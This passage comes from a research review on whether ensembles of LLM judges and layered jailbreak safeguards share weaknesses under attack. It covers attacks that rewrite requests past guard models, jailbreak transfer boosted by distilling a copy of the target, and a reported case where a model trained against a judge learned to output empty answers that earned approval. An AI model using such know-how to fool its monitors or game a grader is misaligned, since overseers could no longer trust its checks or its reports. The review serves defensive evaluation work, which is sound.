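| Diverse wrong answers (Pang and colleagues) | 58.8% | 9.0% |
| Misaligned gradients (Kariyappa and Qureshi) | 19.2% | 8.3% |
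| *TRS* without the smoothness penalty | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE (a 2020 method that diversifies the networks' weaknesses) | 63.8% | 37.1% |
| *TRS* | 44.2% | 50.5% |

The one-step attack is allowed to change each value by twice as much, but it is so much weaker that it makes the ensemble without the smoothness penalty look better than the full method. Under the 50-step attack, that ensemble gets every image wrong. Kariyappa and Qureshi never claimed to stop an attacker with full knowledge, so the second row does not refute them. But *TRS* also reports that alterations still transferred readily between networks within their ensemble and within the one from Pang and colleagues.

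The 50.5% accuracy for *TRS* calls for the same caution because it is an estimate from standard attacks. These attacks left the ensemble from Pang and colleagues with 9.0% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced that design to 0%. In the same comparison, an attack that balances the size of the alteration against success, with no fixed limit on size, left *TRS* with 11.7%, and with 0.1% at a stronger setting. The mathematical limit does not resolve this uncertainty, because it uses the worst values over all possible inputs, and training controls those values only near the training images.

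### Later work (2022 to 2026)

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports tests of three-network ensembles trained with DVERGE, *TRS* and the method of Pang and colleagues. None of the individual networks was robust. When the system picked one network at random for each image, an attack designed for random choice was more effective than a standard one on all three ensembles, by large margins on DVERGE and *TRS*. Picking at random is a different defence from averaging, so this result does not replace the 50.5% figure, but it is another case where ensembles looked more robust under a standard attack than they were.

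More recent methods often combine diversity with adversarial training, which means training a network on altered images with the correct labels. *Learning from Peers* (2025), for example, describes research on ensemble adversarial training as mainly aiming to vary the networks' outputs and reduce transfer between them.

The choice of diversity measure may matter less in newer designs. *Two is Better than One* (2025) tried four diversity penalties in an ensemble of compact networks, including those of Pang and colleagues, Kariyappa and Qureshi, and DVERGE. For each network type, the accuracy figures differed by less than 2.5 percentage points between penalties. In the *TRS* comparison, DVERGE scored 28 points higher than the method of Pang and colleagues. This suggests that most of the newer ensemble's robustness comes from something other than the choice of diversity measure.

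*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a 2019 warning that researchers often measure robustness improperly, and recommends attacks that are adaptive, varied and run until they stop improving. Its own experiments use AutoAttack, a popular collection of four attacks with fixed settings. This makes results easier to compare, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. A defence that survives AutoAttack has passed a minimum test and could still fail against an attack designed for it.

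### How far this applies to judges

The result from Pang and colleagues is the closest warning against relying on benign data. Their networks made up for one another's mistakes better on ordinary images, but a determined attacker still defeated the ensemble on every image. Extra diversity on ordinary inputs therefore need not give any protection under attack, though this result does not show that language-model judges share blind spots.

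Their method also has no direct counterpart for a judge that only approves or rejects. With ten classes, networks can be wrong in nine different ways, and an ensemble can gain when its networks assign probability to different wrong classes. A judge with two verdicts has only one possible wrong answer, so an ensemble of such judges can't gain this way.

Image attacks also have clearer limits than attacks on judges. Researchers can state exactly what an image attacker may do, such as changing each colour value by at most 0.01, and can assume that the right label stays the same. Someone who wants a judge to approve a bad response may rewrite it completely, add claims or change its length and format, as long as it still serves their purpose. No simple number limits these changes, and people may disagree about whether the rewritten response is still bad. Robustness claims about judges are therefore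 harder to define, and harder for other researchers to check with a comparable attack.

But text can also make the search harder because it changes a word at a time. The image attackers with full knowledge could calculate gradients, whereas an attacker usually cannot see a commercial judge's parameters. The full-knowledge image results may therefore overstate how easily such an attacker would succeed, although they are more relevant to judges that anyone can download.

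The evidence also comes from a narrow field. Tramèr and colleagues noted in 2020 that all but one of the defences they had seen at the three conferences were for image classification, and the other was for speech recognition.

One of Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiments resembles choosing judges from different developers. They built an ensemble from four network designs without training it for diversity. Against a transfer attack with a limit of 0.03, its robust accuracy was 10.6%, compared with 8.6% for five networks of a single design. Mixing designs barely helped, even though the attacker never saw the networks' parameters. However, the attacker's substitute ensemble used the same mix of designs, and every network learned from the same training images. Judges from different companies may have less in common than these networks did, and an attacker may not know which judges are on the panel.

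## What has been measured on judges and safeguards under attack

Researchers have measured how judges' errors overlap on ordinary data, and they have attacked language model safeguards. Most studies did only one of these, so the results are hard to combine.

### Near-independence without an attacker

In Yang's tests on actions proposed by AI agents, 1.3% of dangerous actions got past both the text-matching rules and one judge, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two judges failed together nearly five times as often as expected under independence. Pairing judges from different companies reduced this overlap little or not at all.

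Yang still declines to call the rules and the judge independent. Only seven actions got past both, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang set a stricter test based on the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the judge misses an action the rules also missed by the odds that it misses an action the rules caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and a pair passed only if its 90% confidence interval lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed. For one judge, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

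All four pairs passed a looser test, which required only a phi below 0.30. Yang also ran this test on the judge pairs as a check, and discarded it after it passed two judges whose errors clearly overlapped (odds ratio 8.5).

The result also weakened on different data. On 558 risky shell scripts from another team's collection, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On Yang's scale, 0 means that two safeguards' failures overlap as much as their failure rates allow, and 1 means that the failures are independent. Pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions but 0.43 to 0.49 on the scripts, although no attacker had adapted the scripts to these safeguards.

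An attacker could get past the rules and the judge without finding any weakness they share. If the attacker knows the rules and writes a dangerous action that none of them matches, only the judge can stop it. If the judge treats this action like any other dangerous one, it will miss it 10.5% of the time, eight times the 1.3% rate at which the rules and judge both failed on Yang's data. This can happen even if their errors are independent, because the 1.3% is roughly the product of their two failure rates, and the attacker has raised the rules' rate to 100%.

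The attacker could also raise the judge's failure rate, since the judge reads text that the attacker wrote. Yang's data provide only weak evidence about this. Sixty-five of the dangerous actions contain a disguise, such as an encoded command, and these got past two judges at once less often than undisguised actions of similar difficulty. But nobody had tuned the disguises against the judges, and the comparison rests on at most three joint misses. Yang warns developers not to treat near-independence as protection against an attacker who looks for actions that both safeguards miss.

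Improving one safeguard may not make those actions rarer. Adding a set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' failure rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referral to a human as a miss, but the added rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had let through.

### Three questions about a set of safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, did attack their safeguards. They placed seven around a language model and tried to make the model answer 100 harmful requests. Most of the seven are not judges:

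- Two filters look for statistically unusual text.
- Two probes, which are simple classifiers, read the model's internal activity at an early and a middle layer.
- An added instruction makes the model readier to refuse.
- An aggregator sends the model several slightly garbled copies of a request and follows the majority of the responses.
- A guard model, the only judge, is a language model trained to classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe.

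The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to attack. The attacker knew how each safeguard worked, could add text around the request, and tried a median of 720 candidate prompts for each one. An automatic grader classified the model's responses as harmful or not.

Someone who attacks several safeguards can ask three questions, which need different experiments:

1. When the attacker targets each safeguard separately, do the same requests get past all of them?
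2. Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
3. How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled system?

Suppose that an attack on safeguard A gets a request through with one prompt, and an attack on safeguard B gets the same request through with another. Both safeguards have failed on the same request, but if A blocks the second prompt and B blocks the first, neither prompt gets past both. An attacker who targets the combined system might still find a third prompt that does. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version of their study measured whether both safeguards failed on the same request, even with different prompts, but described the result as failure on the same inputs.

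### Correlation between two attacks on an unprotected model

For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests got past each safeguard and calculated phi for every pair. To find out what phi to expect if the safeguards had nothing in common, they also ran the attack three times on the model with no safeguards, using different random choices each time.

Those runs succeeded on many of the same requests. The phi between two runs averaged 0.620 (0.658, 0.637 and 0.564). No safeguard was present, so this correlation cannot come from a weakness that safeguards share.

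The fifteen pairs that did not include the guard model had values between 0.488 and 0.646. The largest excess over the control was 0.026, for the two probes, while the three control values themselves spanned 0.094. The typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The experiment therefore could not distinguish any pair from two attacks on an unprotected model. Without the control, an evaluator might have concluded that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

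Most of the correlation came from shared difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Some harmful requests are easy to get answered and others are hard, whatever safeguard is in place. The average phi for the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%, after Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often the unprotected model answered each request. Some correlation remained, but the experiment could not show that it came from the way any two of the safeguards work.

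The grader caused much less variation than the attack. When the researchers had the same responses graded twice, the two sets of labels had a phi of 0.926. Using a human annotator's labels for the hardest responses lowered the control from 0.620 to 0.594, after which no pair exceeded it.

The six pairs that included the guard model had a phi of only 0.014 to 0.110, but these low values don't by themselves show that the errors were nearly independent. The guard let through 3% of attacks and the other safeguards let through 65% to 75%, and phi cannot go much above 0.11 when the rates are that far apart. The highest value, for the guard and one of the filters, was therefore about as large as it could be, which means that almost every request that got past the guard also got past that filter.

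The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, so a few changes between runs changed phi a great deal. The first two runs gave one control value, 0.504, and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the earlier result. The third run added control values of 0.237 and 0.171, and that conclusion no longer held. An evaluator needs several control runs, especially when attacks rarely succeed.

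### Two safeguards and the same prompt

To answer the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all 800 final prompts from their attacks to every safeguard. Phi between pairs of safeguards now ranged from 0.016 to 1.000.

One of the filters and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, so both returned the unprotected model's response every time. This gave them a phi of 1.000, which is not evidence that they have the same weaknesses. Four of the seven safeguards left at least 770 of the 800 responses unchanged. The guard blocked 786 prompts, and about 1% of the 800 produced a harmful response despite it.

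The researchers detected the inactive safeguards by also calculating each one's phi with the unprotected model. A value near 1 means that the safeguard barely changed which prompts succeeded. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its phi with the unprotected model was 0.965 because most of those prompts would have failed anyway.

The same check would help anyone testing a panel of judges on attacked inputs. Two judges that approve the same responses may share a blind spot, or both may approve nearly everything of that kind. The panel fails in either case, but in the second a developer could improve it a good deal by replacing either judge with almost any other that works.

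### Attacking the assembled system

The third question matters most to a developer, because an attacker faces the whole system. The guard stopped so many of these attacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed could learn little from a system containing it, so they also tested the other six safeguards together. They would have expected the attacker to succeed on 47% of attempts if the only vulnerable requests were those that had got past each of the six separately. An attack on the six together succeeded on 57%.

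The best single safeguard let through 65% of attacks. Combining all six lowered this by 7 percentage points, but the reduction predicted from the separate measurements was 17. On Llama-2, the predicted attack success rate was 1.3%, but the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time against the combined system, slightly more often than against the best single safeguard (5.3%). The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

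These safeguards fail the graded test of adversarial independence. The product of their six separate attack success rates is about 14%, far below 57%. This comparison slightly overstates the failure. When the unprotected model refuses a request, the attack counts as a failure against every safeguard, which makes the product too low.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards, which testing them one at a time cannot reveal. Chance could explain much of it too. Suppose that a pair of safeguards does nothing at all. An evaluator who attacks each one separately is then attacking the unprotected model twice. Each run succeeds on 74% of requests, and with a phi of 0.62 both succeed on

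0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

The evaluator would predict that the pair lets through 67% of attacks, but a single attack on it would succeed 74% of the time. The researchers measured similar gaps, of 7 to 9 percentage points, for their four pairs. Whatever the cause, the separate measurements count a request as protected even if the attack failed by chance, and an attacker who tries again may get it through.

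Interactions did matter on harmless requests. Of 100 such requests, the unprotected Vicuna refused 8, and 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested on its own. The system combining all seven safeguards refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. On a second set of harmless requests, it refused 398 of 400. Testing the safeguards separately had therefore overstated the system's usefulness as well as its security.

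### One guard model, two attackers

The researchers then repeated the attacks with a different attacker, a language model that read the target's replies and revised its own prompts. It tried a median of 24 candidates for each request, about a thirtieth as many as the first attacker. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful response from Vicuna:

| Safeguard | First attacker | Second attacker |
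|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for unlikely text | 72% | 24% |
| Filter for unusual characters and words | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Added instruction | 75% | 7% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The second attacker did worse than the first against everything except the guard, where it succeeded six times as often. Its smaller budget explains its lower success rates but not the higher one. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the second attacker rewrote requests so that the guard classified them as harmless, whereas the first attacker's prompts still looked like attacks.

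They add that the guard is still useful because 81% of the second attacker's attempts against it failed. But 78% of that attacker's attempts failed with no safeguard, so the guard made little difference. An evaluator who had used only the first attacker would have kept only the guard, while one who had used only the second might have chosen the added instruction instead.

The correlations between safeguards under the second attacker led to the same conclusion as before. The control phi was lower, at 0.296, and the largest excess of any pair was 0.030.

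The middle-layer probe's performance on ordinary inputs was also a poor guide to its performance under attack. It blocked 89% of harmful requests in their original wording and none of those altered by the first attacker. At the threshold used, it blocked about 2% of ordinary instructions from the collection on which the threshold was set, but 26% of harmless requests from the test set. The guard blocked plain requests and those altered by the first attacker at nearly the same rate, so that comparison gave no sign of its weakness against the second attacker.

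The researchers conclude that a figure for diversity applies only to the particular safeguards, attacker and target it was measured on. They also point out that their method works best on weak defences. If a safeguard stops almost every attack, too few failures remain to show whether they coincide with other safeguards' failures. The study used two small models from 2023 and tested single messages, not longer conversations. Only one of its seven safeguards was a judge, so it cannot show how a panel of judges would behave.

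### Judges on the output of attacked models

Researchers also use judges to count how often attacks on other models succeed. A judge reads a model's response to a harmful request and decides whether the model complied. Earlier papers had reported that judges agree closely with human raters. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested four judges on responses from four models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels.

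On a set of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, many of the judges had accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the score at which a judge calls a response harmful did not fix this. One judge's scores barely separated harmful from harmless responses under any of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

These figures come from responses that people labelled only after a fifth judge had marked them as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. Every harmless response in the sample was therefore one that the fifth judge had got wrong, so the figures don't show that judges are wrong about half of everything an attacked model writes. The attack may not be the main cause of the low accuracy, since one judge scored only 45% on Llama's responses to unaltered requests. Schwinn and colleagues did not test their four judges on a comparable set of ordinary responses, so comparing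 these figures with earlier agreement figures can't separate the effect of attacks from the effect of choosing harder cases.

The selection makes the result informative about shared errors, because if the four judges' mistakes had been unrelated to the fifth's, they should have recognised most of its false alarms. Even when averaged, the judges' scores had no clear relationship to the human ratings. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

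The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. Accuracy fell from between 0.51 and 0.59 on the full set to between 0.17 and 0.30 on these responses. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have stayed about the same. A shared tendency to call responses harmful could produce this pattern by itself. Judges with that tendency would all be correct on the harmful half of the set and all be wrong on the harmless half, so when the others fail, the remaining judge probably does too. That tendency would still be a weakness that an attacker could use against the whole panel.

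In this setting, the attacker gets credit when the judge labels a response harmful, so a false alarm helps the attacker as a wrongful approval would elsewhere. One of the attacks generated up to 10,000 responses to each request and counted as successful if the judge flagged any of them. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms. Nobody had designed it to fool judges, but repeated sampling was enough to collect the judge's mistakes.

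The paper counts 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%. If the counts are right, more than three-quarters of the responses that the fifth judge flagged were harmless.

### Empty answers and judges from different developers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a shared weakness by accident while training a model with a judge that rewarded answers matching a reference answer. The model's answers shrank to a few words that introduced a solution but did not contain one, and the judge kept approving them.

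They then put together ten fixed responses with no solution in them and gave them to twelve judges on five sets of questions. They also reported most of these judges' accuracy on an ordinary test of grading, which used different questions. The table compares five general-purpose models:

| Judge | Developer | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers approved (average) | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
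|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | OpenAI | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | Meta | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers differed by about three percentage points, while their approval of empty answers ranged from 6% to 81%. The ordinary test showed almost no difference between Claude and Qwen.

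Zhao and colleagues do not report how often several judges approved the same empty answer, but every judge saw the same questions, so Fréchet's limits give a lower bound. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B approved one of the ten responses on 90.9% of questions, and Llama-3-70B approved it on 86.5%. Both must therefore have approved it on at least 90.9 + 86.5 − 100 = 77.4% of the questions. A developer who paired these two judges because they came from different companies would have had little protection against this response of a few words.

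The results for the other three judges are more encouraging. For each response and question set, a panel that required GPT-o1, GPT-4o and Claude to agree could not approve more often than its strictest member. In the published figures, this limit is never above 15.2%, while the most lenient judge approved its worst response 57.7% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude were also weak on different question sets. GPT-4o approved an average of 21.5% of empty answers to the school maths problems and 3.6% of those to the olympiad problems, while Claude approved 4.7% and 28.2%. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this kind of difference makes joint failure less likely, because the inputs that are hard for one judge tend to be easier for the other.

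However, these limits apply to an attacker who uses one response for a whole question set. An attacker who could try all ten on each question would do at least as well, and probably better. One who searched for new responses might find some that all three judges approve. The ten responses did not come from such a search, so they show what a very simple attack achieves, and the panel's strength against a more determined attacker remains unknown.

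Asking one judge several times is no substitute for using different judges. The researchers had each judge reason step by step and took the majority of its five verdicts. The average approval rate for empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Training on examples of the problem worked much better. Zhao and colleagues trained two new judges on 180,000 examples, 20,000 of which were openings of solutions labelled as wrong. Neither judge approved any of the ten test responses more than 5.4% of the time on any question set, and their ordinary accuracy stayed at about 95%. The ten responses were not among the training examples, which favours the repair. But Zhao and colleagues did not report searching for new responses that might fool the repaired judges. Almost all the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed tests their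 designers thought sufficient, so passing a fixed list of tests is weak evidence that the repair would survive an attacker who knows about it.

### The missing test

None of these studies both measured how a panel of judges erred together on benign data and then attacked all its members at once. Yang measured joint errors on benign data for four judges and lists an attack on their joint misses as still to be measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed came closest to attacking a whole panel, but the assembled system they attacked included only one judge. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report that committees of varied models help to resist attacks, but their method reuses attacks that worked on one model and does not search for an input that fools a whole committee.

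Both measurements exist for the image classifiers of Pang and colleagues, whose ensemble corrected more of its members' mistakes on ordinary images but failed on every image under attack. For judges, a panel with a phi near zero might still hold up better under attack than one with a phi of 0.5, but it is equally possible that it would make no difference.

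## When similarity on ordinary data does predict shared vulnerability

Research on jailbreaks provides the strongest support for choosing judges by their behaviour on ordinary data. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks made for one model also work on others, and researchers have tried to predict when this will happen from how the models process harmless text.

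### Comparing 20 language models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. They measured the similarity of two models in three steps:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions. After a model has read an instruction, record its internal state, a long list of numbers, four-fifths of the way through its layers.
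2. For each instruction, find the 100 others that put the model in the most similar states. These are its nearest neighbours.
3. Count the neighbour links that both models have, and divide by the number that at least one of them has.

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every instruction, they have 150 distinct neighbours between them, so their similarity is 50/150 = 0.33. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, which gives 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours. They used harmless instructions so that the models' training to refuse harmful ones would not affect the result.

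They then combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to get 10,329 attack inputs, and collected ten responses to each from every model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. An input's strength on one model, the source, was its average score. It succeeded on another model, the target, if at least one of the ten responses scored 0.5 or more. Sampling ten responses mattered because the scores for nearly one input in five included both 0 and 1.

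The researchers measured transfer with AUROC, the probability that an input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than an input that failed on the target. AUROC is 0.5 if strength on the source does not predict success on the target, and 1 if it predicts success perfectly. They averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so the 380 directed pairs provide only 190 separate results.

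AUROC measures whether the same inputs tend to work on both models, but it doesn't measure the transfer rate. A target that fails on 1% of the inputs and one that fails on 60% could have the same AUROC.

### A warning but not a clearance

No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. If this pattern holds for judges, a developer who wants judges with separate weaknesses can use benign data to discard highly similar pairs, but the remaining pairs may still share weaknesses.

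Suppose a developer has 100 candidate pairs. Twenty are highly similar, and all 20 share weaknesses. Of the 80 dissimilar pairs, 30 also share weaknesses. Discarding the similar pairs raises the proportion without shared weaknesses from 50% to 62.5%, but more than a third of the remaining pairs would still fail together under attack.

Dissimilar models can be vulnerable to the same inputs, perhaps partly because some jailbreaks work on almost every model. Such jailbreaks would raise the AUROC of all pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same problem when two attacks on an unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests.

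Models also share text as an input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, researchers attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words. Soft prompts made for one model almost never worked on the others. A later version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, proposes that attacks through shared inputs such as text transfer readily, while attacks on internal representations transfer only if the models arrange those representations in similar ways. An attacker can send a panel only text, so the attack may depend less on how similar the models are.

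Angell and colleagues instead attribute the transfer of text jailbreaks to similar representations. Both explanations could be partly right if text attacks often transfer even between models with dissimilar representations, and similarity makes transfer more likely.

Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer followed similarity more closely, and the researchers suggest that the relationship strengthens as models grow. This would matter for panels, since many judges are large models. But the evidence for this trend is limited, because only six of the 20 models were that large. Those six form 15 pairs, three of which compare versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

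### Making two models more alike

Two models might be similar and share weaknesses only because the same company trained them on the same data. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues made some pairs more similar through distillation, training each student model on a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never asked a target a harmful question, and they also trained each student on its own refusals of harmful requests to keep its safety training intact.

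They did this with three pairs from different families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the pair that changed most, so its two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation within a family had almost no effect, perhaps because those models were already about as similar as they could become.

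Transfer also rose in all three pairs. The researchers took the inputs that were strong on the student and measured their average success on the target, which is closer to a transfer rate than AUROC is. This average rose for the fixed set of 10,329 inputs and for new attacks optimised with full access to the student. For the new attacks, it rose at every strength threshold they tried.

This is better evidence than the comparison of 20 models that similarity causes transfer, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But distillation also changes other things about a student. Transfer did not rise in step with similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at a single layer. The researchers compared each student with its earlier self. Training the same student on a third model's answers would show whether transfer rises only when the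 student learns from the target. The researchers note that they tried only three pairs, one training set-up and one type of optimised attack.

A revised version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. If its conclusion is right, it helps attackers as well as developers. An attacker who can ask a model ordinary questions can train a copy to resemble it more closely, then practise attacks on the copy. A developer who finds that two judges are dissimilar still does not know how similar either is to a model an attacker might build.

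### Would error correlation work as well?

Angell and colleagues compared internal states, not errors, so their result does not directly support phi as a predictor. Phi might predict less well because it uses less information. A judge that fails on 5% of 10,000 items makes only 500 errors, while the neighbour measure uses a million links for each model. Judges can also fail on the same items for reasons that have little to do with how they represent text, such as ambiguity in the items or a shared rubric.

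On the other hand, an attacker wants to change a judge's verdict, and phi is calculated from verdicts. Two judges could have similar internal states but use different thresholds to separate good responses from bad. A developer can also calculate phi for any judge, whereas the neighbour measure requires internal states, which are available only for open-weight models. The CAPA metric of Goel and colleagues, which compares answers, does not require internal states either, but it too would need testing against attacks.

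Answering this would require the test that has not yet been done for panels of judges. It would need to cover many pairs of judges and account for how easily each judge fails on its own. The closest comparison comes from image classifiers.

### Similarity measured from attacks

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, defined similarity by how well adversarial attacks transfer between models, then tested whether it predicted ordinary errors. They chose 69 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with accuracies between 79% and 83% so that large differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison.

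For each pair, they took images that both networks labelled correctly and altered each one to fool one network, with a limit of about 0.03 on the change to each colour value. They then counted how often the altered images fooled the other network, averaged the two directions and took the logarithm. The table converts their average scores back into approximate transfer rates for two common designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-S:

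| What differed between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 69% | 67% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as how the images were varied | 26% | 31% |
| Design (average over all 69 networks) | 15% | 15% |

Changing the network design reduced transfer much more than retraining the same design did. This supports the common advice to avoid building a panel from near-copies of one model. But all the networks learned from the same photographs, and judges from separate companies don't differ in the same way that network designs do.

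Hwang and colleagues then averaged the outputs of all 2,346 possible pairs of networks and measured how much this reduced errors on ordinary images. Pairs tended to gain less from being combined when attacks transferred more readily between the two networks (correlation −0.32). When a group was more diverse, fewer images fooled all of its networks.

This is evidence that ordinary errors and shared vulnerability are related in the direction that advocates of diverse panels expect. But a correlation of −0.32 means that how much two networks correct each other's ordinary mistakes accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how readily attacks transfer between them. The researchers also used the gain from combining networks, rather than phi, as their measure, and they did not attack the combined networks. They do report that transfer is strongly related to how often two networks make the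 same mistake, but those were mistakes on attacked images.

### When the prediction depends on the attack

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the internal activity of 20 image classifiers and tried to predict transfer from it. They trained a decision tree, a simple prediction method, on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often its prediction was within one percentage point of the measured success rate. Each range covers attacks that aim at a particular wrong label and attacks that accept any wrong label:

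| Type of attack | Predictions within one point |
|---|---|
| Attacker sees only inputs and outputs | 74–96% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for small changes using full knowledge | 71–91% |
| All attacks that use full knowledge | about 3% |

For full-knowledge attacks taken together, the tree did worse than always guessing the average success rate. Other analyses found no single attack whose success followed similarity across all the networks. One network's attacks had among the lowest success rates on the network most similar to it.

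The accurate predictions may not be due to similarity either. The tree also knew how many layers each network had, which could help it recognise networks that were generally easy to fool. The success rates for the well-predicted attacks also varied little, although Klause and Bunzel found that this alone did not explain the accuracy. Surprisingly, some of those attacks succeeded on other networks 94% of the time, while attacks on their original targets succeeded about 87% of the time on average. An attack normally works best on the network it targets.

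The networks' own vulnerability seems to matter. Averaged over all the attacks, transferred images fooled the most vulnerable network 87% of the time and the least vulnerable 68%. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) had already identified the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the model on which the attacker practises as the two main influences on transfer. A weak judge may therefore be fooled by a transferred attack even if it has little in common with the judge that the attacker used. This is a particular concern when a developer adds a small model to a panel because its errors correlate weakly with those of the others.

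An average for a pair of models can also hide the cases that matter most to an attacker. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), researchers made 100,000 altered images from 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits and tried them on 100 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Transfer was very high for a few of the original pictures and low or negligible for most. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter would do much better than the average suggests.

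### Three arguments for measuring ordinary errors

Developers can justify measuring error correlation on benign data even if it predicts correlation under attack poorly, because most people who send bad responses to a panel are arguably not skilled attackers. Some don't intend to fool the panel, and others try only a few changes. Their inputs resemble ordinary ones, so the benign joint failure rate still limits how often their bad responses pass.

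Suppose a panel of judges receives a million responses. Of these, 50,000 are bad in ordinary ways, and the judges all miss the same 1% of them, or 500. Another 100 come from a skilled attacker who succeeds half the time, which adds 50. Ordinary mistakes account for 91% of the bad responses that the panel approves, so a developer who wants to reduce the total should concentrate on them. But if each of the attacker's successes does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the attacker causes 91% of the damage.

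This argument holds for an attacker who makes few attempts, changes the input only slightly and has no access to other people's methods. It fails once someone skilled shares an input that works, because using it takes no skill. For example, anyone could submit the empty answers that Zhao and colleagues tested. The argument also fails for an AI labeller, because training searches for the labeller's mistakes.

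Another argument for choosing judges with a low error correlation is that it takes little work and rules out the worst panels. Ten candidate judges form 45 pairs, and a developer can compare them all after running each judge once on the same labelled items. Results from Hwang and colleagues suggest how much this might help on ordinary data. They sorted their networks into ten clusters by similarity. Five networks from one cluster together made 12.6% fewer errors than their average member, compared with 14.1% fewer for five from different clusters and 14.0% fewer for five chosen at random. Most of the benefit came from avoiding near-copies, and searching for the most diverse group added almost nothing over choosing at random.

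Screening judges for similarity on ordinary data helps against an attacker who can practise on only one judge and relies on the attack transferring to the others. If judges resemble the language models that Angell and colleagues tested, the most similar pairs are the ones to remove. Screening helps much less against an attacker who can test inputs on every judge.

Choosing the pair of judges with the lowest phi can favour weak judges, so the joint failure rate is a safer guide. The lowest of many estimates is also usually too low. If ten judges each fail on 10% of 500 items and their errors are independent, every pair's true phi is 0, but the lowest of the 45 estimates will probably be around −0.09. The developer can correct this by measuring the chosen pair again on new items.

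A panel can help even if its judges' errors are correlated. The five networks from a single cluster still made fewer errors together than their average member made alone. If a panel requires unanimous approval, no attacker can beat it more often than they could beat its most resistant judge alone, given the same number of tries and the same information.

This guarantee requires each judge to read the response separately. It does not cover the safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked, because some of them changed what the model received or how it responded. It also does not cover majority voting, because two weak judges can outvote a strong one.

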